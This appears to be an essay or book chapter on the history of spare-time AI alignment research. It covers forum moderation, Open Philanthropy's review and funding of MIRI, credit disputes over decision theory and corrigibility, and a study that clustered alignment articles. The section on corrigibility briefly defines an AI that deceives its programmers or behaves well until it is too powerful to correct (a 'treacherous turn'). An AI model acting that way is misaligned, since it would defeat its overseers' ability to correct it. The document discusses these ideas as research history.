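It was hard to find out why a post hadn't been promoted, or whether anyone had considered it. One researcher who had published on AI safety complained that he had filled in what looked like a membership application and received no answer. The administrators explained that they didn't normally reply to these forms. He said it had been easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than to get a post onto the Forum. An administrator replied that membership was more like editing a journal than writing for one, because members chose what to promote. He said the researcher didn't currently meet the standard, but admitted that the team might have a blind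 spot about the researcher's kind of work, which was on making AI systems transparent. The administrator estimated that explaining every decision would take two or three full-time staff.

In August 2021 the team began accepting submissions from non-members on the Forum itself. *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021) promised a decision within three days and at least one sentence of explanation for a rejection. It also said that people who worked on alignment professionally might not qualify as members, even if their work was very good. A comment under the FAQ explained that researchers should be able to trust that everything on the Forum would interest them, "even at the expense of some false negatives". A busy researcher might accept that trade, especially since machine-written submissions began adding to moderators' work, but the false negatives mostly hurt people who are unknown in the field.

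### Dai's case for commenting

Wei Dai thought that taking part in forums was a good way to do research as well as to check it. In *Forum participation as a research strategy* (2019), he admitted to some embarrassment when people asked what he did as an "independent researcher", because he mostly commented on other people's posts and occasionally wrote down an idea of his own. But his best ideas had come from doing this, on a series of lists and forums going back to the cypherpunks, a 1990s mailing list about cryptography.

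He gave several reasons why commenting worked. It felt more like play than work, so he rarely had to force himself, though he suspected he was unusual in this. Wanting to avoid a stupid comment made him learn whatever background he lacked. For example, a contest about AI systems that only answer questions led him to read the latest posts on a subject he hadn't been following. His objections to one post often applied more widely, and following many discussions at once let him combine other people's partial ideas, as he said happened with updateless decision theory. He suggested that organisations pay people to spend most of their time commenting, and didn't know of any that did.

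An alignment researcher who broadly agreed with Dai replied that in many fields ideas are common, and the valuable work is showing that one of them succeeds. This often takes long solitary effort that doesn't fit into a comment. He compared debate to arguing about a city's population when someone could take a census. In machine learning, people can argue about how much a change to a model would speed up its learning, or they can make the change, train the model and find out. However, he thought alignment was still short of ideas rather than papers, so Dai's strategy was better at the time.

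Another commenter thought a forum might test ideas as well as generate them. If programmers miss security flaws because of their own blind spots, an idea that has survived many critics with different assumptions should be more reliable than one that a single person has tested. The researcher answered that evidence usually settles more than reasoning does. He also preferred predictions made before an experiment to explanations found afterwards, because many explanations can fit the same result.

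Evidence can also mislead, as he showed with a betting game. A player guesses how a coin will land, winning $2 if she is right and losing $1 if she is wrong. She assumes the coin has a fixed bias that she can learn by playing, but her opponent controls the coin and makes it land against her every time. Whenever she starts to favour heads, it lands tails, and vice versa, so the record looks increasingly like that of a fair coin. She becomes nearly certain that she will gain an average of 50 cents per toss, yet she loses a dollar each time. More tosses can't help her because she has never considered the right explanation. The researcher used the game to make a point about statistics, but it also supports Dai's case, since a bystander might have suggested that the opponent was cheating.

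They also disagreed about the records that debates leave. The researcher complained that long discussions often end with two people agreeing but leave a transcript of little use to anyone else. Dai pointed out that somebody could summarise the discussion in a post, and that academics seldom leave a public record of how they resolved a disagreement. The researcher replied that academics usually leave a paper containing the evidence that resolved it, whereas forum users could write summaries but in practice didn't.

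A member of the LessWrong team expected a serious effort to fix this within a year. When someone checked later, the effort didn't seem to have happened. A colleague listed edited transcripts, organised debates and a system of tags that might grow into a wiki. He had also tried turning comment threads directly into posts, but felt this mostly hadn't worked. The team did publish a summary of one well-known post and its comments. For most other threads, a newcomer who wants to know whether an objection succeeded still has to read the whole argument.

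Some forum users also doubted Dai's post. One worried that without textbooks, literature reviews and longer conversations, online activity could take on a "veneer of productivity" that harmed real work. This is a fair warning, especially for hobbyists, who have nobody to tell them when they are commenting without finishing anything.

### Conferences and journals

Conferences and journals use referees, unlike forums. MIRI's public log of revisions to its papers includes a few made for conferences. For instance, Scott Garrabrant and five colleagues released a technical report in October 2015 and edited it for a conference the following June. The log doesn't record what they changed, so readers can't tell whether a referee had found a mistake or just wanted the report shorter.

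In 2016 Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, described the typical conference review of such work. The referee finds the paper well written and the mathematics correct, but doubts that the mathematics was difficult and doesn't quite understand what problem the paper is trying to solve. This is not surprising, since referees who know an established field can find faulty proofs and missing citations but have no special knowledge of whether an unfamiliar problem matters. Schwarz's report on functional decision theory is an exception, as it addressed both kinds of question. Hobbyists also had to wait for slow reviews and follow academic conventions, which Slepnev found he didn't know.

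### Karnofsky's critique of 2012

A donor has to ask whether the work is worth doing at all, a question referees can leave aside. Holden Karnofsky, then one of GiveWell's two executive directors, asked it about the Singularity Institute in May 2012. He criticised its arguments and its competence as an organisation, and compared it with all other charities seeking donations, not just those working on existential risk.

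Muehlhauser read a draft of *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* before Karnofsky posted it on LessWrong. He generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially those about the Institute's past competence, or mistaken but still without a clear written answer from the Institute. Karnofsky counted this in the Institute's favour. Muehlhauser also argued that the new leadership was already making comprehensive changes.

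In the best-known objection, Karnofsky argued that the Institute had neglected the difference between "tool" AI and "agent" AI. A tool such as Google Maps works out a route and leaves the driver to decide whether to follow it, while an agent acts on its own plans to achieve a goal. If powerful AI could remain a tool, much of the Institute's research on the goals of agents might be unnecessary.

Yudkowsky thanked Karnofsky in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) for the "rare gift" of a detailed and well-meant criticism. He treated the proposal as a kind of oracle, a system that makes plans but doesn't modify itself. The comparison with Google Maps is limited because a driver can judge a route at a glance, and everyone agrees that a faster one is usually better. With a plan for an economy or a new drug, people would have to trust the system's predictions and whatever standard it used to rank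 the options, which brings back much of the original problem. Karnofsky was right, though, that the Institute should have explained this earlier. It had existed for twelve years, and its executive director conceded that it had no clear written answer.

Holden Karnofsky's critique of the Singularity Institute was so long that readers had trouble following the replies. One reader tried to give each objection its own thread, such as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. This made the discussion easier to follow, but nobody had the job of deciding which objections the Institute had answered.

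### The Open Philanthropy review

Karnofsky and MIRI kept talking and published several of their conversations in 2013 and 2014. By 2016 he was running Open Philanthropy, which had made AI risk one of its priorities and was considering a grant to MIRI. Open Philanthropy asked for research from the previous 18 months, and MIRI sent five items: three finished papers, an unfinished draft by Vanessa Kosoy, and a new result, which MIRI wanted to keep confidential, on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements.

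Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, and two of them reviewed each of the four written items. Open Philanthropy also commissioned anonymous reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. It assigned two of these outside reviewers to each item except the paper on proof-checking software, for which it could find only one suitable person. These assignments account for seven of the eight outside reviewers. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, heard the confidential result in person.

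Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand why MIRI thought its research would make AI safer. Everyone involved on Open Philanthropy's side then met for a day. Dewey and Christiano had both been MIRI research associates, so MIRI had little reason to think the panel was hostile.

The reviewers generally thought the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress. It also concluded, with less confidence, that MIRI's theoretical research had little potential to reduce the risks of AI compared with other work Open Philanthropy could fund. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. AI has since advanced through deep learning.

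The advisers also compared the five items, taken together, to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They thought a supervised student would have done substantially better.

### What the reviewers found

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) shows what expert readers could add to forum comments and how much experts can disagree.

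The best-received paper, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about software that must prove an update is safe before installing it. Because of Gödel's theorem, such software has trouble trusting a new version that reasons in the same way. Fallenstein and Kumar get around this by assuming that enormous infinite sets exist, nested one inside another. A program that assumes *n* of them can trust a successor that assumes *n* − 1. The outside reviewer knew of no earlier working system that could support this nesting to any chosen depth, and guessed that only about 20 people had the background to start such a project immediately. But the reviewer noted that they hadn't tried it on a real self-updating program. Both advisers whose reviews appear doubted that practical AI systems would run into the problem, because they expected such systems to reason by rules of thumb, not formal proof.

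"Inductive Coherence", by Garrabrant and three colleagues, is about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. Nobody knows the 10<sup>100</sup>th decimal digit of π, so a probability of 1/10 that it is 7 seems sensible. In standard probability theory the probability has to be 0 or 1, because the digit is already determined. The paper gives an algorithm whose probabilities obey certain logical rules as it runs longer. One reviewer objected that its running time grew as a double exponential. A running time of 2 to the power 2<sup>*n*</sup>, for example, exceeds 10<sup>308</sup> steps when *n* is 10. The reviewer also suspected that someone who stopped the algorithm early would have no way to tell how far its answer was from the final one.

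The paper that fared worst, "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", was about predicting the results of computations that take longer and longer. If the delays grow exponentially, a forecaster has seen only about 13 results after a million steps, too few to learn which of several methods is best. Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor therefore aimed for a weaker guarantee and gave an algorithm that eventually predicts as well as the best possible method, provided that method is among those it is comparing.

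One reviewer found gaps in the proof of their main theorem. The proof used a formula that puts an upper limit on the probability that a total will reach some number M. The formula is valid only if M is fixed in advance, but the three had used a value that depended on chance. As an example, the reviewer supposed that M was the total itself. The total is then certain to reach M, but the formula gives a probability below 1. The reviewer thought the proof could be repaired with considerable effort. A forum reader could in principle have spotted the error, but only one who knew probability theory well and was willing to check a long proof line by line.

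The two outside reviewers of this paper disagreed about earlier research. One listed nine relevant works, at least one of which already covered unbounded delays, while the other knew of no other paper on the problem. They also disagreed about how hard the results were to obtain. One thought a junior professor could reproduce them in a couple of weeks and would need a month or two to write them up correctly. The other thought a competent graduate student would need "a day or two".

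### Soares's predictions and replies

Before the reviews began, Open Philanthropy asked Soares what he expected. He thought it unlikely that outside reviewers would call any of the four written items good. He published his answers afterwards, with his replies to the reviewers, in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016).

| Item | Good | Middling | Bad | What reviewers thought |
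|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy's draft, "Optimal Predictors" | 25% | 35% | 40% | Opinions very mixed |
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | 60% | 20% | Sound but not very interesting |
| Fallenstein and Kumar's paper | 10% | 65% | 25% | Impressive |
| "Asymptotic Convergence" | 8% | 57% | 35% | Gaps in the proofs, little new |

In its public response, MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and mostly in line with these predictions. The reviews did match the predictions, with two exceptions. Soares had given only a 10% chance of success to the paper that reviewers liked best. He had also written that he would be "quite surprised" if anyone called the result in "Asymptotic Convergence" incorrect, and at least one reviewer did.

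He accepted many of the criticisms. He agreed that the proof was "a bit lax", and Taylor posted clarifications that dealt with two of the gaps. He didn't mention the objection about M in his reply. He rejected the suggestion that a simple standard method would have done as well, because the paper contained an example designed to make that method fail. If he is right, the reviewer had read the proof carefully but missed the point of an earlier section. He also argued that even a hopelessly slow algorithm was progress, because existing theories of ideal reasoning couldn't run on any computer.

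MIRI's main defence was that neither paper on probability mattered much alone, but trying to combine them had led to the confidential result, logical induction, which it considered far more important. Yudkowsky had argued in advance that difficult mathematics was the wrong thing to look for. In his view, progress in AI safety mostly meant stating problems clearly, and a good solution would have a core so simple that a reviewer would think "Oh I could have thought of that". He may be right about good solutions, but reviewers would react the same way to a trivial one, so anyone who can't rely on MIRI's own judgement needs another way to tell the two apart.

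Open Philanthropy had also misunderstood Soares's low odds. He meant them as a warning that these papers were little evidence of the quality of MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy thought he meant only that the outside reviews would be uninformative, so it still gave weight to its own advisers' opinions of the papers. Soares had put the chance of a good outside review at over 40% for a different paper, on how agents can reason about other agents like themselves, but Open Philanthropy had left it out because it didn't meet other criteria. One reader of his explanation thought that blaming the result on poor understanding made MIRI look more like "a mystical tradition than a research group", given how much time Dewey had spent on it.

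### The $500,000 grant

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget, with a strong chance of renewal. Had it been fully supportive, it would have given about $1.5 million a year for two years. It was unsure of its own judgement, especially because Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these subjects the longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. It also wanted more researchers and a wider range of approaches in the field, and it credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else paid attention. Part of the grant compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review.

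Besides its reservations about the papers, Open Philanthropy thought that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of alignment, or afraid of being associated with it. It was also concerned that only one of MIRI's staff had much practical experience of machine learning.

The review is limited evidence about volunteers because most of the authors were paid MIRI staff. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer employees to judge whether hiring more would be worthwhile. Kosoy was the clear exception, a research associate whose draft MIRI had listed among its most noteworthy results. Soares thought her mathematics looked impressive but the draft was badly written and very unfinished, so he gave it the highest odds of both a good review and a bad one. Open Philanthropy published reviews only of the finished papers, so outsiders can't see what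 her reviewers objected to.

If the advisers are right that a supervised graduate student gets much more done than an unsupervised one, most hobbyists were at a disadvantage, because they had no supervisor. Forum readers could tell them that a step was wrong, but were much less likely to warn them beforehand that a problem wasn't worth a year of evening work.

### Dewey's doubts and the larger grant

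In 2017 Dewey, who by then led Open Philanthropy's work on technical safety research, gave his own view of MIRI's theoretical programme. MIRI wanted a complete and principled account of how an AI should reason and make decisions. It argued that without one, designers would make many mistakes, and even small ones could be catastrophic. Dewey thought a mature version of the theory had about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if they did little other alignment research, and about a 10% chance given the other research they would probably do.

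He had three main doubts. He couldn't find a case in which anyone had used a complete theory of this kind to fix or design a real AI system. Few AI researchers had found the work convincing, even among those who took alignment seriously. And he thought it more promising to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He argued that such a system wouldn't have to imitate human judgement perfectly if it could tell when it was in an unfamiliar situation and check with a person.

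Dewey was careful about treating unpopularity as evidence. He believed that MIRI's decision theory was a significant step forward for philosophy, and that few professional philosophers supported it because of social and communication difficulties. He considered the same explanation for the reception of MIRI's other research but rejected it. The reviewers had mostly described the papers accurately and had praised one of them, which he wouldn't have expected if they were simply prejudiced against outsiders. He had also talked to Open Philanthropy's advisers at length and thought their opinions came from technical knowledge.

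Soares replied that basic theory had often proved useful, as with Bayesian probability in machine learning. He compared the mistakes he feared to one made in the early 1970s, when the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. That choice still causes security flaws. The comparison shows how hard a small early decision can be to undo, but it isn't evidence that MIRI's theory would identify such decisions in advance.

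Another commenter questioned whether Dewey's comparison was fair. Christiano's work on learning from people had received perhaps a tenth or less of the online discussion that MIRI's had, and the commenter worried that it looked more promising only because fewer people had tried to find fault with it. Several people had apparently looked into it but never written down their criticisms.

Dewey was ambivalent about paying MIRI to expand its theoretical work. In the same year, however, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The annual amount was two and a half times the previous one and about half of MIRI's expected budget. One reason was that Open Philanthropy had since made other grants in the field, so a large one to MIRI would no longer look like a special endorsement. The other was that a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI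 safety had reviewed logical induction very positively. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of comparable standing who was as excited about MIRI's research. It remained sceptical overall, but now thought the work had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable.

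## Who got the credit

Academic papers list their authors and references, and universities look at both when hiring. Unpaid alignment researchers mostly wrote posts, comments and emails, and nobody had settled how to credit those. A public comment is fairly easy to credit because it has a date and a public link. For a private email, outsiders depend on a recipient to tell them who thought of what.

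Pseudonyms cause a different problem. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* thanks a reader with the username eigengender for comments on a draft, and says that very little of its theory is original. The credit is generous, but eigengender couldn't mention it in a job application without giving up the pseudonym.

### Whether to publish formally

Before Yudkowsky's paper on timeless decision theory appeared in 2010, LessWrong users argued about whether his work counted as research. Critics cited the academic rule that unpublished work doesn't count, and one called the theory "vaporware". Yudkowsky replied that he had very little tolerance for status games and would rather deal with academics willing to discuss a blog post. He expected that if a journal published his work, the same critics would ask which prominent scholars supported him, and then whether the whole field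 agreed.

Vladimir Nesov denied that there was any such rule, since people have often built on work that circulated informally. He thought readers needed an explanation clear enough to follow without doing their own research project, and that once it existed, publishing it was usually easy.

Wei Dai agreed and gave an example. He had published a cryptographic design only on a mailing list and his homepage, yet Google Scholar listed more than eighty citations of it. His example shows that informal work can get academic credit, but not that it usually does. Dai's 2003 message on evolution was just as public but went almost unnoticed.

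Dai also gave Yudkowsky practical advice. Dai hated status games too, but he could ignore them because he didn't need funding for his research. The Singularity Institute lived on donations, and most potential donors weren't experts in AI or decision theory. "What do they have to go on except status?" he asked. He thought it fairly rational for hiring and funding committees to insist on formal publications. Yudkowsky called this fair enough but said that other things had a higher priority, which was why he was writing a book on rationality instead of a paper. Dai was right about donors. A respected researcher's praise later helped MIRI win its larger grant from Open Philanthropy.

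Dai also wanted a proper write-up because Yudkowsky had explained the theory well enough for him to understand it intuitively and get ideas from it, but not well enough for him to look for flaws. Someone who tried to reconstruct the theory and got stuck wouldn't know whether the mistake was theirs or Yudkowsky's, and would probably give up. Yudkowsky answered that he had already listed the flaws he knew of. He could have attached Greek letters to the parts he hadn't worked out, but he thought causal decision theorists had fooled themselves that way. That is a good reason to avoid false precision, but Dai had asked for more detail rather than symbols.

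Another reader had considered doing the work himself. He estimated he would need several years of study in related fields before he could trust his own reasoning, and he didn't have the allies to get enough status in return. He concluded it would be more practical to earn money and donate it so that someone else could finish the theory. Issa Rice, who began *Timeline of decision theory*, lists among its gaps "the time they tried to hire a philosophy prof to write up TDT?"

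Skipping journals had few drawbacks for someone in Dai's position. He kept his evenings for new ideas, avoided referees, and could get a publicly dated record of an idea within minutes by posting it on a forum. The drawbacks were greater for anyone who hoped to be paid for research later. Skipping journals also removed the usual reward for finishing a theory and writing it down so that strangers can check it, which is the dullest part of the work.

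### The dispute over Muehlhauser's history

In his 2012 history of AI risk, Luke Muehlhauser described how LessWrong discussions had led to a workshop and then a private mailing list on decision theory. He first called the list's output some of "the most advanced work in decision theory" in the world. Nesov, who had contributed to that work, begged him to stop calling it advanced, saying that this was false in many senses and broke the norms of communication in any case. Later that year, Vladimir Slepnev discovered that academics had been publishing on part of the subject since 2004, which supported Nesov's objection.

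Nesov also objected to Muehlhauser's statement that Yudkowsky's paper on timeless decision theory summarised some of the group's results. According to Nesov, the results were Yudkowsky's own, and LessWrong had had little effect on the paper. He said the forum had instead produced the many variants of updateless decision theory (UDT), which Muehlhauser's sentence left out. These variants used some of Yudkowsky's ideas but didn't directly develop his theory.

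Muehlhauser changed both passages. He called the work "most interesting" instead of "most advanced", described the paper as a summary of Yudkowsky's "earlier results", and added a clause pointing to later results on LessWrong. This was quicker and easier than correcting a journal article. But in the revised account of the decision theory work, he still names only Yudkowsky. He gives the titles of two forum posts without saying who wrote them, and he doesn't mention Dai, Nesov, Slepnev or Gary Drescher.

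Some readers thought the history gave Yudkowsky too much attention. One laughed out loud at a section headed with his name, and another suggested naming the section after his ideas instead. Muehlhauser had apologised in the post for treating Yudkowsky at greater length than the other main figures, and explained that the two worked together. Someone else said people often dismissed AI risk as science fiction and asked him to mention that Vernor Vinge had been a computer science professor as well as a novelist, but the text still introduces Vinge as a novelist.

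Outsiders sometimes failed to credit academics too. Muehlhauser complained that in *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had invented his own terms and cited hardly any relevant research. He listed more than thirty works that Yudkowsky could have cited, the earliest from 1952. In 2006, Yudkowsky was still writing that, as far as he could tell, there were "no existing major works to cite".

### How Drescher's puzzle became Slepnev's

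When Slepnev published the "agent simulates predictor" puzzle in 2011, he credited it to Drescher, who had sent it to the private list a year earlier. Drescher then commented, "just to give due credit", that he had distilled the puzzle from versions of the prisoner's dilemma with a similar problem, which Dai and others had already discussed. Distilling them was a real contribution, because a puzzle with one predictor and two boxes is much easier to remember and argue about than a scattered discussion. But without Drescher's comment, forum readers would have had no reason to connect Dai with the puzzle's origin.

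The academic paper *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) then cited Slepnev's post for an example of an agent that does worse because it is better at predicting. In the example, a human and an AI each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The human knows that the AI can predict people very well, and writes 9. The AI foresees this and can do no better than write 1.

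Soares and Fallenstein's reference list includes Slepnev's post but nothing by Drescher. Readers have to look up the post to learn about Drescher's part, and read the comments under it to learn about Dai's. Nobody behaved badly, since Slepnev named Drescher, Drescher named Dai, and Soares and Fallenstein cited the public page. But the credit went to the person who had made the idea public, because academics can't easily cite a private list.

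### Dai in the academic papers

In their 2015 paper, Soares and Fallenstein credit UDT to Dai and cite his August 2009 post in the same format as their other sources, with a title, a date and a web address. The post appears in the alphabetical reference list between articles from the journals *Synthese* and *Theory and Decision*.

They divide UDT into two ideas and give a history of each. The first is that an agent should choose a whole policy before taking its observations into account. They trace this to the philosopher David Gauthier in 1994 and to a 2004 paper by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, and note that in 2010 Christopher Meacham proposed a procedure similar to Dai's. The second is that an agent should consider what would follow if its decision algorithm gave a different output everywhere it runs. They credit this to Yudkowsky and, independently, to the philosopher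 Wolfgang Spohn.

Meacham's paper, "Binding and its Consequences", appeared in the journal *Philosophical Studies*. Dai's post has the earlier date, but a philosophy paper can take a year or more to go through review and editing, so the dates don't establish who had the idea first. Posting did give Dai a public record of what he had written by 13 August 2009.

Dai got much less space two years later in *Functional Decision Theory*, where Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) present what they call "an entirely new decision theory" and acknowledge its forerunners in one sentence of the overview. They write that many people have explored "ideas reminiscent of FDT", including Spohn, Meacham, Yudkowsky himself, Dai, Drescher and Gauthier. They credit the philosopher James Joyce more specifically, for influencing the theory and for the representation theorem they borrow.

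"Reminiscent" looks like a weak word for Dai's contribution, especially since Soares had described it carefully in 2015. Dai regards functional decision theory as a variant of UDT. In Yudkowsky and Soares's defence, their theory depends most on the second of the two ideas, which the earlier paper had credited to Yudkowsky and Spohn. The main fault is that the list of six names doesn't show who proposed what. A philosopher new to the subject couldn't tell from it that Dai had built a rival theory, or that Meacham had arrived at something similar within academic philosophy.

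Formal publication also affected which of Drescher's ideas they cited. Their list includes his book, *Good and Real*, but not metacircular decision theory, which he had proposed only in a LessWrong comment. The list also includes Gauthier, although Schwarz had complained in his referee's report that Gauthier was missing.

### Who named corrigibility

An AI is corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or switch it off. The word became standard through a paper by three MIRI researchers and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute, but none of the four seems to have coined it. In May 2014, Yudkowsky asked on Facebook for help naming the concept. Robert Miles, known for his videos explaining AI safety, suggested "Corrigible Reasoning". He took "corrigible" in its dictionary sense of "capable of being corrected, rectified, or reformed", and pointed out that other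 AIs would then be "incorrigible".

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) takes its title from a word Miles suggested in a Facebook comment and uses his phrase "corrigible reasoning" in the text, but it does not thank him and has no acknowledgements section. MIRI's October 2014 announcement, *New paper*, names only the four authors. *Corrigibility* does credit terms that came from publications. It attributes "goal-content integrity", an agent's tendency to protect its existing goals, to Stephen Omohundro. It also credits Bostrom with "treacherous turn", for an AI that behaves well only until it is too powerful to correct, and "perverse instantiation", for an outcome that satisfies the wording of a goal but not its intention.

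Christiano credited Miles with the term in a 2017 post on corrigibility, and a researcher who later surveyed the word's meanings repeated the credit on the Alignment Forum. Yudkowsky questioned it there. He remembered coining the term himself after some brainstorming, possibly at a MIRI workshop, though he admitted that his memory for such things was unreliable. He said he usually avoided claiming credit because it reflected badly on the field that he had invented so much of it.

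Another user was 94% confident that the word had come from the Facebook thread but had trouble finding it. After someone linked to the comment, Yudkowsky agreed that Miles had invented the word, but he wanted to distinguish naming a concept from inventing it. The researcher changed his text to say that Miles had suggested a name for ideas already under discussion at MIRI.

That division is fair, because Soares and colleagues' definition of corrigibility goes far beyond the dictionary's. Their corrigible agent must at least tolerate correction and preferably help with it. It must not deceive or manipulate its programmers, it should repair its safety measures or report that they have broken, and any new agents it builds must also be corrigible. Miles contributed two words, and one sentence of thanks would have been enough to credit him. Without it, his credit depended for years on people's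 memories and a company's hard-to-search website.

### People missing from the record

Most participants in the early mailing lists left even less trace. Muehlhauser estimated that people had spent hundreds of thousands of hours discussing AI risk on lists, on forums and in person. He named nine posters from the early lists, two of whom, the investor Peter Thiel and the WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange, are famous for other reasons. He also noted that list members had discussed Friendly AI, oracle AI (a system that only answers questions) and "nanny AI" (one that watches over humanity) long before academic publications made those proposals better known. The works he cited for them date from 2008 and 2012, so a reader relying only on those references would date the ideas years too late and credit the wrong people or only some of the right ones.

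Some contributors are known only from a single mention. In May 2007, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran blogged about conversations with Joshua Von Korff, who had apparently devised a decision procedure that recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem but still smoking in the smoking lesion problem. Two years later, LessWrong posters were looking for a procedure that did both. According to *Timeline of decision theory*, it is unclear from Easwaran's post when Von Korff had the idea or whether he ever wrote it up. Nick Hay, Marcello Herreshoff and Peter de Blanc collaborated with Yudkowsky on his largely unpublished work on self-modifying AI, and outsiders can't tell what any of them contributed.

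Editors and organisers, such as the assistants who put in most of the hours on Muehlhauser's history, are easy to overlook because their work is meant to make other people's ideas clearer. Compilers at least produce something with a title. *[draft] Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* was meant to survey every major proposal for dealing with the danger. When its writers started, they hadn't met anyone who knew all the proposals. A survey like this preserves credit for the people in it, but later writers may cite the survey instead of the scattered posts and papers behind it.

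People who build timelines and archives help decide who else is remembered, often while they are still learning the subject. Rice wrote the first version of the decision theory timeline. Its list of gaps includes a note that several posts by cousin_it, Slepnev's username, probably belong in the timeline, but the note's writer didn't yet know enough to choose which ones.

Other gaps are probably permanent. Hal Finney, who wrote about Dai's 1999 proposal for assigning probabilities to observers, once told the everything-list that he used to have a website on the subject, udassa.com. By the time the Wayback Machine saved a copy, the domain was up for sale. A summary from Finney's personal pages survives, but it is unclear from Rice's timeline whether the lost site contained anything more.

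## Which approaches unpaid work favoured

Unpaid researchers didn't have to please an employer, a grant committee or a journal, so they could try ideas that a professional might have considered bad for their career. Their admirers think this freedom widened the range of approaches to alignment. Critics think unpaid work narrowed it, because the volunteers had read the same blogs, liked the same puzzles and looked to one another for approval.

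### What people could do at home

Spare-time research leaned towards theory, as one would expect. Someone with a full-time job can think about Newcomb's problem on the train, but training and testing an AI system takes computers, data and usually colleagues who can help when it doesn't work. Updateless decision theory and the proof that two FairBots cooperate needed no equipment. Alexander Turner did run experiments on his penalty for side effects, but only on tiny grids.

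Cost can't be the whole explanation, because MIRI's salaried staff mostly chose theory too. Experiments also used to be cheaper. In late 2025, the journalist Celia Ford wrote in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that less than a decade earlier, training a language model took only a handful of graphics processors. A frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000. Universities could afford the earlier hardware, and some of the programmers on LessWrong probably could as well.

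Cost also doesn't explain which of the cheap subjects people picked. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the field should cover any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems. Many AI safety researchers would accept that definition, yet they often treat bias, misinformation and breaches of privacy as marginal. Some of the work on these harms consists of classifying them or arguing about what fairness requires, which a hobbyist could do at home as cheaply as decision theory. The early contributors' best defence is that hardly anyone else was thinking about superintelligence. That justifies specialising, but it also means they chose their subject for reasons other than cost.

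Unpaid contributors chose their topics partly by taste. A LessWrong reader asked a decision theory enthusiast why the subject deserved priority over other basic research. The reader could imagine decision theory leading to a Friendly AI, but could tell a similar story about solid-state physics, in which cheap new technologies calm world politics and armies then take more care with AI. The reader didn't want to discourage anyone, since people work best on what they are passionate about. That is a good reason for one hobbyist to study decision theory, but a small group who all share the same passion will leave much other work undone.

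Choosing theory also made people more dependent on their readers. Someone who runs an experiment alone can learn from the result that an idea is wrong, but a hobbyist with a thought experiment needed other people to look at it, and most of those willing to were on one forum.

### Sorting the articles by topic

In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) tried to measure what alignment researchers wrote about. They focused on 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 papers from arXiv, where scientists share papers without waiting for peer review. They used a language model to turn each title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, with similar lists for texts on similar subjects.

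The researchers then sorted the articles into five groups with a standard method called k-means. The computer places five centres among the articles, assigns each article to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats this until the groups settle. It is trying to minimise

Σ<sub>k</sub> Σ<sub>x in group k</sub> ‖x − μ<sub>k</sub>‖²

where x is an article's list of numbers and μ<sub>k</sub> is the centre of group k. Adding groups can always reduce this total, so somebody has to judge when another group no longer helps much. Kirchner and colleagues settled on five and named them after skimming the articles and checking who had written the most.

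| Group | Articles | Usual outlet | Share by the five most prolific writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations (basic concepts and mathematics) | 988 | Alignment Forum | 45% |
| Value alignment (learning what people want) | 670 | Alignment Forum | 25% |
| Tool alignment (systems such as language models) | 593 | arXiv | 13% |
| Agent alignment (systems that act in an environment) | 567 | arXiv | 29% |
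| AI governance | 383 | Alignment Forum | 18% |

Articles that two of the five wrote together count twice, so the shares that include them are slightly too high. Even so, a few people clearly dominated foundations, the oldest of the five subjects. *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, the forum version of the study, describes this work as "insular" and poorly integrated with applied research.

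The three most prolific writers on foundations, Stuart Armstrong, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, had research jobs at the Future of Humanity Institute or MIRI. The division between outlets therefore doesn't show that the forum's theory came mainly from people without equipment, although it is consistent with that explanation. The study also provides little direct evidence about hobbyists. Most of the articles date from after 2017, and the researchers used some 28,000 LessWrong posts only for comparison, which left out anyone whose work never reached the Alignment Forum.

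Counting articles exaggerates the amount of theory, since a forum post can take an afternoon while an experimental paper can take several months. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledged that their method favoured questions that are easy to write about. They also warned that the language model might have separated posts from papers partly by their formatting, and that researchers had avoided publishing on some important topics because they thought them dangerous.

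Part of the gap between theory and practice came from missing data. The number of arXiv papers seemed to fall after 2019 only because the researchers had relied on bibliographies last updated around 2020. They trained a program to recognise alignment papers and used it to find the missing ones, which filled some of the space between foundations and agent alignment. A reader asked whether including these papers from the start would have changed the groups. The researchers replied that the original groups were still coherent but might change slightly if they sorted the papers again.

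### "Viewpoint X"

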